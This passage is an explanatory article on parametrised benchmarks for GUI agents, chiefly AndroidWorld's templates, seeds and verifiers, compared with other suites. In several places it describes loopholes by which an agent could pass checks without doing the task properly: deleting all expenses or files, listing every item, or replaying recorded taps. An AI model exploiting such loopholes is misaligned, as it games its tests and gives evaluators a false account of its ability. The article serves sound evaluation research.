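# Parametrised task suites for measuring how well GUI agents generalise

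## What is a parametrised task, and what is it meant to measure?

A GUI agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical user interface. It receives an image of the screen and responds with taps, clicks and typing. Some papers call it a "computer-use agent". Researchers test these agents by giving them small tasks on a phone, a website or a desktop computer and counting how many they finish. In a parametrised task suite, each task's names, numbers, dates and settings change from one test to the next.

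A task template is an instruction with slots, together with the code that sets the task up and checks it. Each slot is a parameter, and giving every parameter a value produces a task instance. A typical instruction is "Enter a new contact for {name} with phone {number} without saving". One instance fills the slots with Bob Clark and 334-879-5137, and another with Ivan Adams and 725-130-4440. *Generalization in Online Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Agents* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair as its example of a training task and a matching test task.

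The template comes, in slightly different words, from AndroidWorld (Rawles, Clinckemaillie et al., 2024), a phone benchmark with 116 templates across 20 Android apps. A random number generator picks the values, and anyone who starts it with the same number, called the seed, gets the same instance. Before the agent begins, the template's code puts the phone into an initial state. For example, a task about deleting a file needs that file to exist, preferably among other files the agent should not delete. When the agent stops, a program called the verifier checks whether it completed the task. If the task was to send a text message, the verifier looks in the phone's message database for that text and number. The Bob Clark task leaves nothing in any database because the agent must not save the contact, so the verifier checks the screen instead.

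In between, the agent repeatedly observes the screen and acts. AndroidWorld supplies a screenshot and the accessibility tree, a structured list of the buttons and text fields on the screen that Android keeps for assistive software. Some agents use both, but the one that Gu and colleagues trained uses only screenshots. That agent can take nine actions: tap, long press, type, scroll, go to the home screen, go back, open an app, answer a question, and declare the task finished. At each step, it chooses an action based on the instruction, the current screen, and the history of earlier screens and actions. The reward is 0 at every step except the last, when the verifier sets it to 1 or 0. Each attempt is called a run, and the success rate is the share of runs that the verifier accepts.

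### What the changing values are for

Suppose an agent has practised the Bob Clark task so often that it has in effect memorised the taps and keystrokes. It will pass that task every time, but given the Ivan Adams task, it will type "Bob Clark" and fail. An agent that can fill in a contact form will take the name from the instruction and pass both. Parametrised suites test agents on fresh instances, which should distinguish those that have the skill from those that have only learned one instance.

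An agent has some probability *pᵢ* of passing each instance *i* that a template can generate, and its "skill" at the template, as the term is used here, is the average of *pᵢ* over all those instances. Researchers can't run every instance, so they estimate skill from a sample. Skill in this sense doesn't describe what happens inside the agent, and it covers only the instances the template can generate. If a calendar template only draws dates from one month, a perfect score doesn't show that the agent can handle dates in other months.

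The inference is also somewhat unreliable in both directions. An agent could pass every instance of the contact template by replaying one fixed sequence of taps and copying two values out of the instruction. The definition above counts this as a skill, but a narrow one, because the form, its fields and the route to them never change. An agent may also fail a fresh instance without having memorised the old one, because some values make a task harder. For example, a calendar event for next spring takes more paging than one for tomorrow. Comparing one old instance with one new one therefore provides very little evidence, and a fair test needs a good number of each.

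Some templates can't support the inference at all. "Turn wifi off", for example, has no slots. When Gu and colleagues generated AndroidWorld tasks from many seeds, 38 of the 116 templates produced the same instance every time.

### Four levels of novelty

Apps contain templates and templates generate instances, so a test can be new to an agent to different degrees. For an agent that has already met the Bob Clark task, the levels look like this:

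| Level | Example | What is new |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same instance again | Bob Clark, same number, same initial state | Nothing |
| A new instance of a known template | Ivan Adams, another number | The values |
| A new template in a known app | Create a contact and save it | The goal, and some of the steps |
| A new app | Create a contact in a contacts app the agent has never met | The screens, labels and route, and sometimes the goal as well |

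Changing the names and numbers in a task tests the second level. It shows whether the agent puts the right values from the instruction in the right places and whether it can adapt when those values change the steps required. It gives no direct evidence about the two lower rows of the table.

The levels record what an agent has seen before, not how difficult a task is. One of the held-out templates in Gu and colleagues' experiments reads "Add a location marker" for a given place in a maps app. The training set included "Add a favorite location marker" in the same app, and the agent solved both by searching for the coordinates. The held-out template counts as new, but it closely resembles one the agent trained on. Gu and colleagues also note that developers rarely release their training data, which makes it hard to rule out an overlap with the test. When the data is undisclosed, an outsider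 often can't tell whether a given test belongs in the first row or the second.

Testing on a "new app" can mean two different experiments. Gu and colleagues change the app and the templates together, training on some apps and testing on different tasks in other apps. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) changes only the app. For example, "Set an alarm for 6:00 PM" has the same parameters, initial state and success condition in every clock app they use, and only the interface differs. Across eleven agents, the average success rate was 38.7% on the apps that AndroidWorld uses and 27.3% on the unfamiliar ones. A suite that varied only its parameters would not have revealed this drop.

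An axis of variation is one thing that a benchmark can change while holding the rest fixed. Examples include the task's parameters, the app, the data already stored on the device, and the appearance of the screen (language, wallpaper, icon positions). A phone with four hundred contacts is a different test from a phone with none, even if the instruction is the same.

### The standard error of a success rate

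A success rate is an estimate from a limited number of runs, and a different draw would have given a somewhat different figure. If *n* runs are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the standard error of the measured rate is

SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

The best agent in Rawles and colleagues' original experiments completed 30.6% of the 116 AndroidWorld tasks. That gives √(0.306 × 0.694 / 116) ≈ 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points. Two standard errors either side is a rough 95% interval, so the plausible range runs from about 22% to 39%. (Pedantically, 30.6% of 116 is 35.5 tasks. A few AndroidWorld tasks combine two jobs and give half credit for one, which is presumably where the half comes from. The formula assumes a plain pass or fail and slightly overstates the error when there is partial credit.)

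This range is wide enough to matter when comparing two agents. The same agent scored 25.4%, or 5.2 points lower, when it received annotated screenshots as well as the accessibility tree. If the two sets of runs were independent, the standard error of the gap would be about 5.9 points, so these figures alone are weak evidence that the screenshots did any harm. A task-by-task comparison might be more informative, because both versions attempted the same tasks. Otherwise, a more precise comparison requires more runs, and halving the standard error takes four times as many.

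The independence assumption in the formula is important. A hundred runs of the Bob Clark task would give a precise estimate of the success rate on that task, but little information about the template as a whole, because they sample only one instance.

### Checking the outcome instead of matching a demonstration

Many earlier benchmarks had no verifier. A person did the task once while the researchers recorded each screen and action. The test then showed the agent the recorded screens one at a time and compared its proposed action with what the person had done. *Android in the Wild* (2023), a large dataset of phone demonstrations, came with code for this comparison. Two taps match if they land no more than 14% of the screen apart, and the agent gets a complete score only if every action matches. According to the paper, this method is cheaper than live testing and reproducible, "at the expense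 of accuracy".

The accuracy suffers because a screen usually offers more than one sensible action. After typing a query into a search bar, a user can press enter, tap the magnifying glass or pick a suggestion. *CoCo-Agent* (2024) reports a hand check of 500 predicted actions, of which 118 differed from the recorded label. Only 54 of those contradicted the recorded episode outright, while the other 64 were consistent with the goal and so arguably acceptable.

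In *MobiBench*, Im, Jo and colleagues (2025) had annotators mark every valid action at each step of 508 phone tasks, and found an average of 2.95 per step. An agent that chose at random among that many valid actions would match an eight-step recording about once in 5,700 attempts, even though every action it took was valid. Real agents tend to prefer the same obvious routes as people, so matching underestimates their performance by less than this. Im and colleagues measured an underestimate of up to 16 percentage points.

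Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, give the problem a name, partial verifiability, and some mathematics. If the agent's action matches the recorded one, the action was valid (assuming that the recording is right). If it doesn't match, the test can't tell whether the action was wrong or merely different. They prove a lower bound on *J*, the probability that the agent completes the task live:

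*J* ≥ 1 − *H* · *C* · (1 − *M* − *η*)

*H* is the maximum number of steps. *M* is the matching score, the average probability that the agent takes the recorded action on the recorded screens. *η* is the average probability that it takes a different valid action on those screens, which *M* doesn't count as a match. *C* measures how much the screens the agent reaches on its own differ from the recorded ones, and equals 1 if they don't differ. The bound also assumes that a failed run contains at least one invalid action and that the agent never reaches a screen outside the recorded set.

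In a ten-step task with *C* = 1 and a matching score of 0.6, the bound guarantees success if the agent's remaining actions are all valid alternatives, which makes *η* 0.4. If *η* is 0.3, the guarantee falls to zero. The matching score is the same in both cases, and the recorded data does not show which one applies.

Tests built on recordings also can't credit an agent that opens the wrong menu, notices and backs out, because a recorded screen doesn't respond to the agent's actions. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) describes this as reducing GUI control to imitation. Yang and colleagues also put the errors in action types and coordinates at roughly 20% in AndroidControl, a widely used dataset of recordings.

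A more basic obstacle to grading a parametrised suite against demonstrations is that each demonstration covers only one instance. Someone may have recorded the Bob Clark task, but there is no recording for Ivan Adams or any other contact the template can produce. A verifier takes the parameters as input and checks for the name and number drawn with the seed, regardless of how the agent completed the task.

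Matching is still used. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026), for example, reports step-by-step scores on recorded data alongside its live results. *OpenCUA* (2025) describes an offline test that accepts several actions per step, and its scores rise and fall with live success when agents are limited to 15 steps. So matching, at least in this more forgiving form, can be a decent way to rank agents without running them live, but it is a poor way to measure how often they complete the task.

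Verifiers can still reject valid solutions. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a manual audit of runs on OSWorld-Verified, a desktop benchmark. The auditors found no false positives among the runs that the benchmark's checking scripts had accepted. They did find valid solutions among the rejected runs, partly because some scripts accept only one way of doing the task. For example, a script failed an agent that had completed its task with shell commands instead of the graphical interface.

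## How does AndroidWorld generate and check a task?

AndroidWorld runs on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone on an ordinary computer. The emulator imitates a Pixel 6 with Android 13 and needs about 2 GB of memory and 8 GB of disk space. Some of AndroidWorld's 20 apps come with Android, such as Settings and Contacts. The others, which include apps for notes, recipes, expenses, maps and music, come from F-Droid, a public collection of open-source Android apps. Rawles and colleagues kept each F-Droid app at a fixed version. The built-in apps can't change either, because their versions depend on the version of Android.

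All the apps work without a login and keep their data on the phone. A shopping app would depend on a company's servers, and the company could change the stock or the screens between runs. Even the three templates that use the Chrome browser open a file on the phone instead of a live website.

At the start of every task, AndroidWorld sets the phone's clock to 15:34 UTC on 15 October 2023. One template asks for a calendar event "for tomorrow", so the right date is always 16 October. If the phone kept real time, an agent tested on 31 January would have to navigate to the next month, while an agent tested a week earlier would not. The answer to "What is my next upcoming event?" could also change during an afternoon.

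### One text message from start to finish

Each template that asks the agent to do something is a short piece of Python code. Rawles and colleagues print a simplified version for SendSms, whose instruction is "Send a text message using Simple SMS Messenger to {number} with message: {message}". A run goes like this:

1. The template draws a random phone number and a random message, and stores both. Suppose they are 555-0142 and "The keys are under the mat".
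2. It puts the two values into the slots of the instruction.
3. It empties the phone's message database.
4. The agent works on the phone until it declares the task finished or reaches the step limit, which is 12 for this template. The limits are roughly twice the number of steps that people needed.
5. The verifier reads the message database and looks for a message with that number and that text.
6. The template empties the message database again.

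Emptying the database before the run prevents a false pass. If an earlier run with the same seed had succeeded and then crashed before the clean-up, its message would still be in the database, and the verifier would pass an agent that had done nothing.

The instruction and the verifier both use the values stored in the first step. If a researcher varied the instruction but left the verifier looking for the message about the keys, an agent that correctly sent a new message would fail, and an agent that replayed the old one would pass. Rawles and colleagues see this as a weakness of earlier test environments with fixed tasks, where the check is likely to break when the parameters change. They argue that drawing random values is easy by comparison, and that most of the effort goes into writing checks that stay valid for all of them.

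For SendSms, the verifier only looks up two stored values, but other templates need some calculation. One reads "In Simple Calendar Pro, delete all events scheduled for this {day_of_week}". If the draw gives Thursday, the template must convert this to 19 October 2023, put events on that date before the run, and check afterwards that they are gone. In another template, the draw decides whether the agent should add text at the top of a note, add it at the bottom or replace the existing text. The verifier then needs the complete text the note should contain after that edit.

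### Reading storage instead of the screen

The verifiers access the phone's data through the Android Debug Bridge, a developer tool that lets a computer read and change the files, databases and settings where the phone's apps keep their data.

Checking the database is simpler than checking the screen because the database always stores the phone number and the text in the same two fields. A screen check would have to work for every number and message that the template can draw, whether the agent finishes in the conversation, in the list of conversations or on the home screen. It would also have to allow for the fact that the list might cut off a long message and the app might add spaces to the phone number.

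Storage checks are also easy to reuse. To check whether a file exists, Rawles and colleagues use the same test in file management, note-taking and media playback tasks. Many Android apps store their records in SQLite, a common database format, so one method of finding new or deleted rows works for many of them.

Of the 116 templates, 91 ask the agent to do something and 25 ask it a question. In Rawles and colleagues' list of the 91, 41 verifiers query a database, 24 inspect files, one does both, and 14 ask the operating system about its state, for example whether Bluetooth is on. Only seven read the screen, in cases such as a timer that the agent must set but not start. (The list puts the other four under text matching. This is probably a slip, because the sample code for two of them reads system settings and a database.)

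Both screen checks and storage checks can be too strict. Ecosyste.ms' *google-research/android_world issues and pull requests*, a public index of changes to the AndroidWorld code, lists a change that relaxed the stopwatch's screen check because the stopwatch can appear in more than one form. *ScopeAct* (2026) describes a storage check that adds ".m4a" to the name of an audio recording that already ends in ".m4a", and so rejects the correct file.

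Since the verifiers mostly don't check how an agent completes a task, they can also grade an agent that never sees the screen. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents only a command line to the phone. The best, Claude Code with the model Opus 4.7, completed 71.8% of AndroidWorld's tasks, against 69.3% for the best GUI agent that the researchers ran themselves. The researchers also worked out command sequences that pass 103 of the 116 templates. Most of the remaining 13 involve reading images, drawing, or recording sound and video.

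A pass therefore shows that the phone ended up in the right state. If the researchers gave the agent a way to act other than through the graphical interface, a pass doesn't show that it can operate one. Bypassing the interface can also make an agent fail. One of the command-line agents picked the right three recipes from a text file and wrote them straight into the recipe app's database. The verifier rejected the result because the agent had left two unused fields as nulls, the database's marker for a missing value, where the app stores empty text.

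### Noise items and partial credit

Rawles and colleagues add what they call "noise", items that resemble the target but aren't part of the task. The file-deletion template creates other files beside the named one, and a template for making a video playlist adds videos that don't belong in the playlist. Without the extra files, an agent could complete the deletion task by deleting the first file it saw.

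Noise, such as extra recipes in a recipe app, can make a task longer without changing the instruction. "Delete the following recipes from Broccoli app" appears in versions with and without noise. Noise raises the step limit from 10 to 20 for a single recipe and from 24 to 34 for several. These limits are based on how many steps people took, so the extra recipes seem to have made the task longer for people.

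Noise doesn't guarantee that the verifier will catch a careless agent. The playlist verifier compares the full list of videos with the one in the instruction, so a single extra video means failure. But the sample code for deleting a file only checks that the named file is gone, so an agent that emptied the whole folder would apparently pass.

The command-line study has a similar gap. Gu and colleagues added 45 templates built in the same way as AndroidWorld's, and in one, the agent must delete all expenses under $1. The seed creates about 20 expenses between $1 and $100 and three to five under $1. The verifier passes the agent if no expenses under $1 remain, so an agent that deleted every expense would also pass. *What Memory Do GUI Agents Really Need?* (2026) follows AndroidWorld's method of writing targets and distractors into the apps' storage, but its verifiers can also check that the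 distractors are untouched.

In the templates that combine two jobs, the verifier runs the usual check for each job and takes the average. For one that asks the agent to create a note and then send its contents as a text message, this gives:

score = (note exists + message exists) / 2

Each term is 1 or 0, so an agent that writes the note but never sends it gets 0.5. Rawles and colleagues can build such composite tasks with little extra work because they already have the two checks. They also expect partial credit to help developers improve an agent step by step.

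The setup has to make sure neither half of a two-part task is already done. In "Turn on WiFi and open {app_name}", an agent would get half credit for doing nothing if the Wi-Fi were already on. Partial credit also slightly changes what the average score means, because two half-finished tasks count as much as one success and one complete failure.

### Questions about stored data

AndroidWorld checks tasks from the 25 question templates differently, because a correct run leaves nothing new in storage. The agent looks up information and submits its answer through a special action, and the verifier compares that answer with the expected one.

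Rawles and colleagues define these tasks as structured records instead of separate Python programs. For each app, they write code once to read these records and fill the app with data, so a new question about the same app needs only a new record. A language model can draft the record, but a person has to review it because drafts sometimes have missing or invented fields, or a question that is too vague.

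The simplified record for SimpleCalendarEventsOnDate begins with the question "What events do I have {date} in Simple Calendar Pro?" It also asks for the titles only, separated by commas if there are several. The rest of the record contains:

- The values that the parameters can take. The printed example gives one for each: 15 October 2023 for the date, 11:00am for the time, 30 minutes for the duration and "Data Dive" for the title.
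- The event that answers the question, described with the same slots. With these values, the setup code creates a half-hour event called "Data Dive" at 11:00am on 15 October.
- An exclusion condition, which keeps the random noise events from changing the answer. Here it rules out any noise event whose start date equals {date}.
- The expected answer, which is the title of the target event.

If the random generator produces a team lunch on 18 October and a dentist's appointment on 15 October, the lunch can stay because it doesn't affect the answer. Without the exclusion condition, the appointment would stay too, and the correct answer would include both "Data Dive" and the appointment. The verifier would still accept only "Data Dive", so it would mark an agent's correct answer wrong.

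An exclusion condition has to match the question closely. The one in the printed example checks only start dates, so it would not exclude an event that began late on 14 October and ran into 15 October, if the generator can produce one.

AndroidWorld computes the expected answer from the initial state with one of a few functions. "Identity" returns a stored value unchanged, such as the title of an event. "Count" returns the number of matching items, and "sum" adds up their values. If the target data for a question about running consists of three runs of 4,000, 5,500 and 6,000 metres, the count is 3 and the sum is 15,500 metres. The noise could include bicycle rides from the period the question covers, or runs from another month, but not a fourth run within the period covered.

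Another template asks about the longest activity of the week. The identity function is enough for this, without a function for the maximum, if the exclusion condition rules out any longer activity of the same kind. AndroidWorld presumably does something like this.

Gu and colleagues use no exclusion conditions in a template that asks "Which of my expenses are above my average spending?" Their code first creates random expenses, then calculates the average and stores the names of those above it as the expected answer. No stray expense can make this answer wrong, because the calculation includes every expense. However, the verifier only checks that each expected name appears in the agent's reply, so an agent that listed every expense on the phone would pass.

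The format of the answer also matters. For a question about how many activities of one kind the user did in a week, AndroidWorld requires "a single integer", and the sample code converts the agent's reply to a number before comparing it, so "three" could fail where "3" would pass. The question templates therefore specify the expected format, but this means they also test whether an agent follows formatting instructions.

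### What a new seed changes

A seed can change the instruction, the initial state and the expected result, but it doesn't have to change all of them:

| Task | Instruction | Initial state | Expected result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Send a text message | New number and message | Same empty message database | A message with the new values |
| Delete a file | New file name and folder | New target file and noise files | The new target file is gone |
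| List the events on a date | New date | New target event and noise events | The new event's title |
| List expenses above the average (Gu and colleagues) | Same | New expenses | The names above the new average |

The instruction in the last row has no slots, so it reads the same every time. An agent that had memorised an earlier answer would still fail, because the expenses are different. AndroidWorld's own "Delete the newest note in Markor" has no slots either, so any variation has to come from the notes on the phone. Reading the instructions is therefore not enough to tell which templates vary.

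The seed doesn't change the wording around the slots, the app's version, screen layout or colours, or the phone's clock. A new value can still lead the agent to a different part of the same layout. When adding an expense, for example, the agent can see the category "Housing" straight away but has to scroll sideways to reach "Food".

*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) classifies AndroidWorld as varying a single axis, the task instance, because it doesn't vary things like the theme or the initial app data independently. The initial state often changes, as the table shows, but the same seed determines both the instruction and the stored data. To test whether a crowded calendar makes a question harder, a researcher would have to keep the date and event in the question the same and change only the number of other events. Changing the seed doesn't do that, so the researcher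 would need to write additional code.

Rawles and colleagues used seed 30 for their main results. A setting controls how many parameter combinations the software draws for each template, so a researcher can test several instances of it. Gu and colleagues, for example, used seeds 7, 30 and 1234 to turn their 45 templates into 135 instances.

### Changes to the code since the paper

In later instructions for the public code, Rawles and colleagues still describe 116 tasks, 20 apps and a Pixel 6 with Android 13. On 18 November 2024, they changed the step limits to about twice the number of steps people needed on average. In June 2025, they added experimental support for Docker, which packages software with everything it needs to run and should make the setup more consistent across computers.

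Smaller changes affect individual tasks. The index at Ecosyste.ms covers a few months up to about February 2025, and the fixes listed there include these:

- The stopwatch could keep its state from one task to the next, so the maintainers made the code clear it before and after each run.
- Text in the images that AndroidWorld generates could run past the edge. In a task that asks the agent to copy expenses or recipes from a picture, the verifier might then expect words that the agent couldn't see.
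- The setup for question tasks now clears only the relevant database.
- The verifier for text messages now checks whether the phone is stuck on the sending screen, in case the emulator has failed.

Two versions of AndroidWorld can therefore differ in the step limit, the initial state or the check, even with the same seed. Repeating a test exactly requires the code version as well as the seed.

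## How do other benchmarks vary their tasks?

Generating tasks from a seed predates AndroidWorld. In *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) wanted to test agents that use the web with a keyboard and mouse, but real websites change from day to day. For some tasks, they paid online workers to write questions and answer them on real websites, and saved the web traffic to make an offline copy. They also wrote MiniWoB, a set of tiny web pages that work without the internet.

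A MiniWoB page measures 160 by 210 pixels and contains one small task, such as ticking checkboxes or picking a date. A script in the page generates the details when the test begins. In an example from *Basic Usage*, in the Farama Foundation's current documentation for the benchmark, a researcher resets a two-button page with seed 42 and gets the instruction "Click button ONE." The same script creates the buttons, the instruction and the success check, so nobody has to prepare new instances by hand.

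*Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) extended MiniWoB into MiniWoB++. Some of the added tasks vary more than names and numbers. One shuffles the order of the fields in a form, another changes the form's layout, and a third uses synonyms for the labels that the agent has to find. According to Farama Foundation's *Environments List*, some email tasks draw their wording from 100 templates. One agent, which first imitated ten demonstrations and then learned by trial and error, completed 99% of the forms with varying layouts but only 5% of those with shuffled fields.

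The same seed doesn't always produce exactly the same MiniWoB++ page. The Farama Foundation marks 25 of the 128 tasks as not fully repeatable, because things like animation timing or state left over from the previous run can change the page.

### Values that people write in advance

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses working websites built from open-source software, including a shop, a discussion forum and a code-hosting site, and filled with data from real ones. A short script can generate a page with two buttons, but not a convincing online shop. The sites start with the same data in every test.

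Researchers wrote WebArena's instructions by hand, turned them into templates and chose several values for each slot. For example, "create a {site1} account identical to my {site2} one" gives one task with Reddit and GitLab, and another with GitLab and the shop. This produced 812 tasks from 241 templates. Nothing is randomised at test time, so every agent gets the same tasks.

The list is short because each task needs its own answer or check. For example, someone had to look through the shop's records to find that Samantha Jones was the customer with the most cancellations. Two people answered each question of this kind, and a third settled any disagreement. AndroidWorld avoids this work by calculating the expected answers in code.

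Writing values by hand has the advantage that one template can produce tasks with different steps. For "Fork metaseq", the agent copies one code repository into the user's account. "Fork all repos from Facebook" comes from the same template, but the agent has to find several repositories and copy each one. A generator that drew repository names at random would never have produced the second task.

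Unlike AndroidWorld, WebArena also doesn't prepare a fresh initial state for each task. Researchers reset the websites before testing the next agent, but changes made during one task can spoil a later one. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) describes software that runs several web benchmarks through one interface. The software must run some WebArena tasks before others, which limits it to running two to four at a time.

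*WorkArena* (Drouin, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) also uses values prepared in advance, but on a much larger scale. Its tasks use ServiceNow, a commercial platform where employees order equipment, fill in forms and look up company information. Each of the 33 tasks has a template written by a person and a set of predefined values, and a seed selects among the values. This gives 19,912 instances, including 5,000 from the five form-filling tasks and 1,000 from a single task about searching a knowledge base.

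For the knowledge-base task, the researchers started from a list of facts, had GPT-4 write articles containing them, and generated questions about each fact. They also stored acceptable variants of the answers, so an agent can reply "85%" where the article gives a satisfaction score of 8.5/10. They did all of this before testing any agent. *WorkArena++* (2024) added 682 harder tasks with the same design.

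### Stored lists and fresh draws

In 2024, Rawles and colleagues compared AndroidWorld with other benchmarks. The first three columns below come from their table, and the last gives corrections and later counts.

| Benchmark | Templates | Average instances per template | Corrections and later counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniWoB++ | 114 | Unlimited | 125 templates in BrowserGym (December 2024), 128 in the current documentation |
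| WebArena | 241 | 3.3 | 812 / 241 is closer to 3.4 |
| WorkArena | 29 | 622.4 | 33 templates, with an average of 603.4 |
| OSWorld | 369 | 1 | Still 369 in a May 2026 description |
| AndroidWorld | 116 | Unlimited | 38 templates give the same instance for every seed |

The WorkArena figures probably come from an earlier version. Leaving out the four dashboard-reading tasks, which have 1,862 instances in total, gives exactly 29 templates and an average of 622.4 instances per template.

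"Unlimited" is a less informative entry than it looks. The column shows an average, and a single template with unlimited instances is enough to make the average infinite. That is how AndroidWorld can have an infinite average while a third of its templates never change. Nor does a large number of instances mean that they differ much. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues rate the "seed diversity" of MiniWoB++ as medium and that of WorkArena as high, which is the opposite order from the table. (Several of them also worked on WorkArena.)

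The number of templates also depends on how they are counted. The 128 MiniWoB++ tasks include 12 easier versions for debugging and six copies with the animations or delays removed. BrowserGym treats each of the 812 WebArena tasks as a separate template with no variation, although they can also be grouped into 241 templates that each vary a little.

For a single test, a long stored list of task instances can be about as good as generating new ones without limit. Drouin and colleagues ran ten seeds per WorkArena task, so they used at most 330 of the 19,912 instances, or less than 2%. The difference matters more when an agent is also trained on the benchmark. If a template has 600 stored instances and the agent has practised on 300 of them, about half of the instances in a test drawn from the whole list will be familiar. Researchers can prevent this by setting some instances aside for testing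 and keeping track of which ones. If the template instead draws a random phone number and message for every run, an exact repeat is very unlikely even without a reserved set.

A stored list is easier to inspect because researchers can check every instance before the test and remove any that don't work, whereas a bad combination of random values might only turn up during a run. Random draws also produce new instances only if the seed changes. If every laboratory ran AndroidWorld once with seed 30, it would in practice be a list of 116 fixed tasks.

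### What a fixed task makes easier

Some benchmarks don't vary their tasks. In OSWorld, a desktop benchmark from 2024, each of the 369 tasks has one goal, one checking script and one saved state of a virtual computer, according to *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made the same choice for the 201 phone tasks in *MobileWorld*. They objected to AndroidWorld mainly because it had become too easy, with the best agents completing more than 90% of it by December 2025.

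MobileWorld's tasks are longer and more complicated than AndroidWorld's. About 62% involve more than one app, compared with 9.5% in AndroidWorld, and the same GPT-5 agent took an average of 27.8 steps per task instead of 14.3. To include apps that normally depend on a company's servers, Kong and colleagues hosted open-source substitutes themselves, such as Mattermost in place of the workplace chat app Slack. This lets the verifier read the server's database as well as the phone's storage.

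In 22% of the tasks, the instruction leaves out something the agent needs. In one task, the agent must email "Hello" to Kevin, whose address isn't on the phone. The agent has to ask the user, who is played by a language model with the address in its prompt. Another 20% of the tasks combine the phone with outside tools. In one of these, the agent fetches a software project's description from GitHub through a direct connection, then opens the chat app and posts a summary.

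Tasks like these are easier to build when the values are fixed. For the email to Kevin, the researchers need to keep one address off the phone, put it in one prompt and check for one message. A template would have to do this for every name it could use, and make sure that no other app showed the address. This takes more code, and more can go wrong. A fixed task also gives every agent the same test, so no agent can score higher just because it got easier values.

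But a pass covers only that one instance. Because the starting point is fixed, an agent can also pass by replaying recorded actions without looking at the screen, as *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* demonstrates on OSWorld and MobileWorld.

### DigiWorld and its five criteria

The same paper, which researchers at Meta published in May 2026, introduces a benchmark called DigiWorld. It has 15 Android apps that the researchers built themselves, including apps for email, banking, food delivery and booking flights. Of its 387 templates, 237 are for tasks the agent must carry out and 150 are for questions it must answer. A typical template is "Send $<amount> to <recipient>". The benchmark has slightly more than 4,300 instances, an average of about 11 per template.

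Besides the parameters, DigiWorld independently varies each app's data profile (its stored accounts, messages and so on), visual theme and starting screen, with about ten options for each. An agent might have to send $50 to Alice on a phone with three contacts in light mode, or with fifty contacts in dark mode. Changing AndroidWorld's seed can't separate the effects of data, theme and starting screen.

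The paper puts the number of possible configurations at over 3.2 million. Simple multiplication gives a little more:

4,300 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 4.3 million

The difference is presumably due to rounding and to automatic checks that remove combinations that wouldn't work. Most of these configurations are variations on the same requests. A template has more than 8,000 configurations on average but only about 11 sets of parameters, far fewer than in WorkArena. Changing the stored data can still change the task, since a request like "Find the most recent transaction" has a different answer in each data profile.

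The researchers designed DigiWorld around five criteria, which they abbreviate as PRISM:

- **Privileged verification:** the verifier checks the app's internal data, not a screenshot or a language model's opinion.
- **Realistic environments:** the apps look and work like real ones.
- **Integrity-checked configurations:** a program confirms in advance that each configuration is possible, consistent and not already complete.
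- **Sandboxed execution:** the benchmark needs nothing from outside and can return to exactly the same initial state.
- **Multifactorial variability:** at least two axes of variation can change independently.

They then rated ten earlier benchmarks. Besides those described above, these include VisualWebArena, a version of WebArena with tasks about images, and REAL-bench, which uses replicas of popular websites. WebVoyager uses live websites, DigiData-Bench uses live phone apps, and OpenApps uses simple made-up apps with adjustable content and appearance.

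| Benchmark | Privileged | Realistic | Integrity | Sandboxed | Multifactorial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AndroidWorld | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| OSWorld | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| MobileWorld | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| VisualWebArena | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| WorkArena | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| MiniWoB++ | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly |
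| OpenApps | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| REAL-bench | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| WebVoyager | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| DigiData-Bench | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| DigiWorld | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The researchers chose the five criteria and rated the benchmarks themselves, and only their own benchmark meets all five. However, some of them also worked on DigiData-Bench, which tied for last.

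A few of the ratings are debatable. Under the paper's rules, real apps and close copies of them count as fully realistic, and other purpose-built apps count as partly realistic, so OpenApps gets "partly". DigiWorld's apps are also purpose-built, so its "yes" depends on how closely they resemble commercial products. WorkArena gets "no" for integrity, although Drouin and colleagues wrote a program for each task that solves it automatically, partly to confirm that the task can be done. MobileWorld gets "yes" for sandboxing, but according to an appendix to the same paper, 40 of its tasks need outside cloud services and some of the others need live internet access.

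## Can recorded actions pass a fixed task?

In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, researchers at Meta tested recorded actions on OSWorld and MobileWorld, where each task has a fixed starting point, and on their own benchmark, DigiWorld. They ran a leading AI model on each benchmark and stored the actions from one successful run of every task it completed. A script of about 1 MB, which they call a replay agent, performed those actions in the same order without reading the screen. It failed any task the model had never completed, because it had no actions to perform.

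| Benchmark | Source of the recordings | Model's success rate | Script's success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld (96 tasks) | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.7% | 6.9% |

On OSWorld, the script and the model effectively tied, with scores half a percentage point apart, or about two tasks. On MobileWorld, the script passed about eight more tasks than the model whose recordings it used.

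The MobileWorld comparison covers only 96 of the benchmark's 201 tasks. The researchers left out the 40 tasks that need outside cloud services, for which they had no credentials, and 57 that use the social network Mastodon or the chat app Mattermost, whose servers were unstable on their machines. They also left out eight shopping tasks that failed in every run with every model, apparently because of a fault in the app. The two MobileWorld scores therefore can't be compared directly with published results for the whole benchmark.

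DigiWorld draws a new combination of task values, stored data, visual theme and starting screen for each test, and there the script's pass rate was only 6.9%. It still passed some simple navigation tasks, such as opening the contacts list or logging out, where the right button stays in the same place, but it failed almost every task that involved searching or filtering. Because these all change at once, the pass rate doesn't show how much of the drop comes from the new task values. A script that starts on an unexpected screen can go wrong with its first tap, even if the instruction hasn't changed.

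### Why the script can beat its own source

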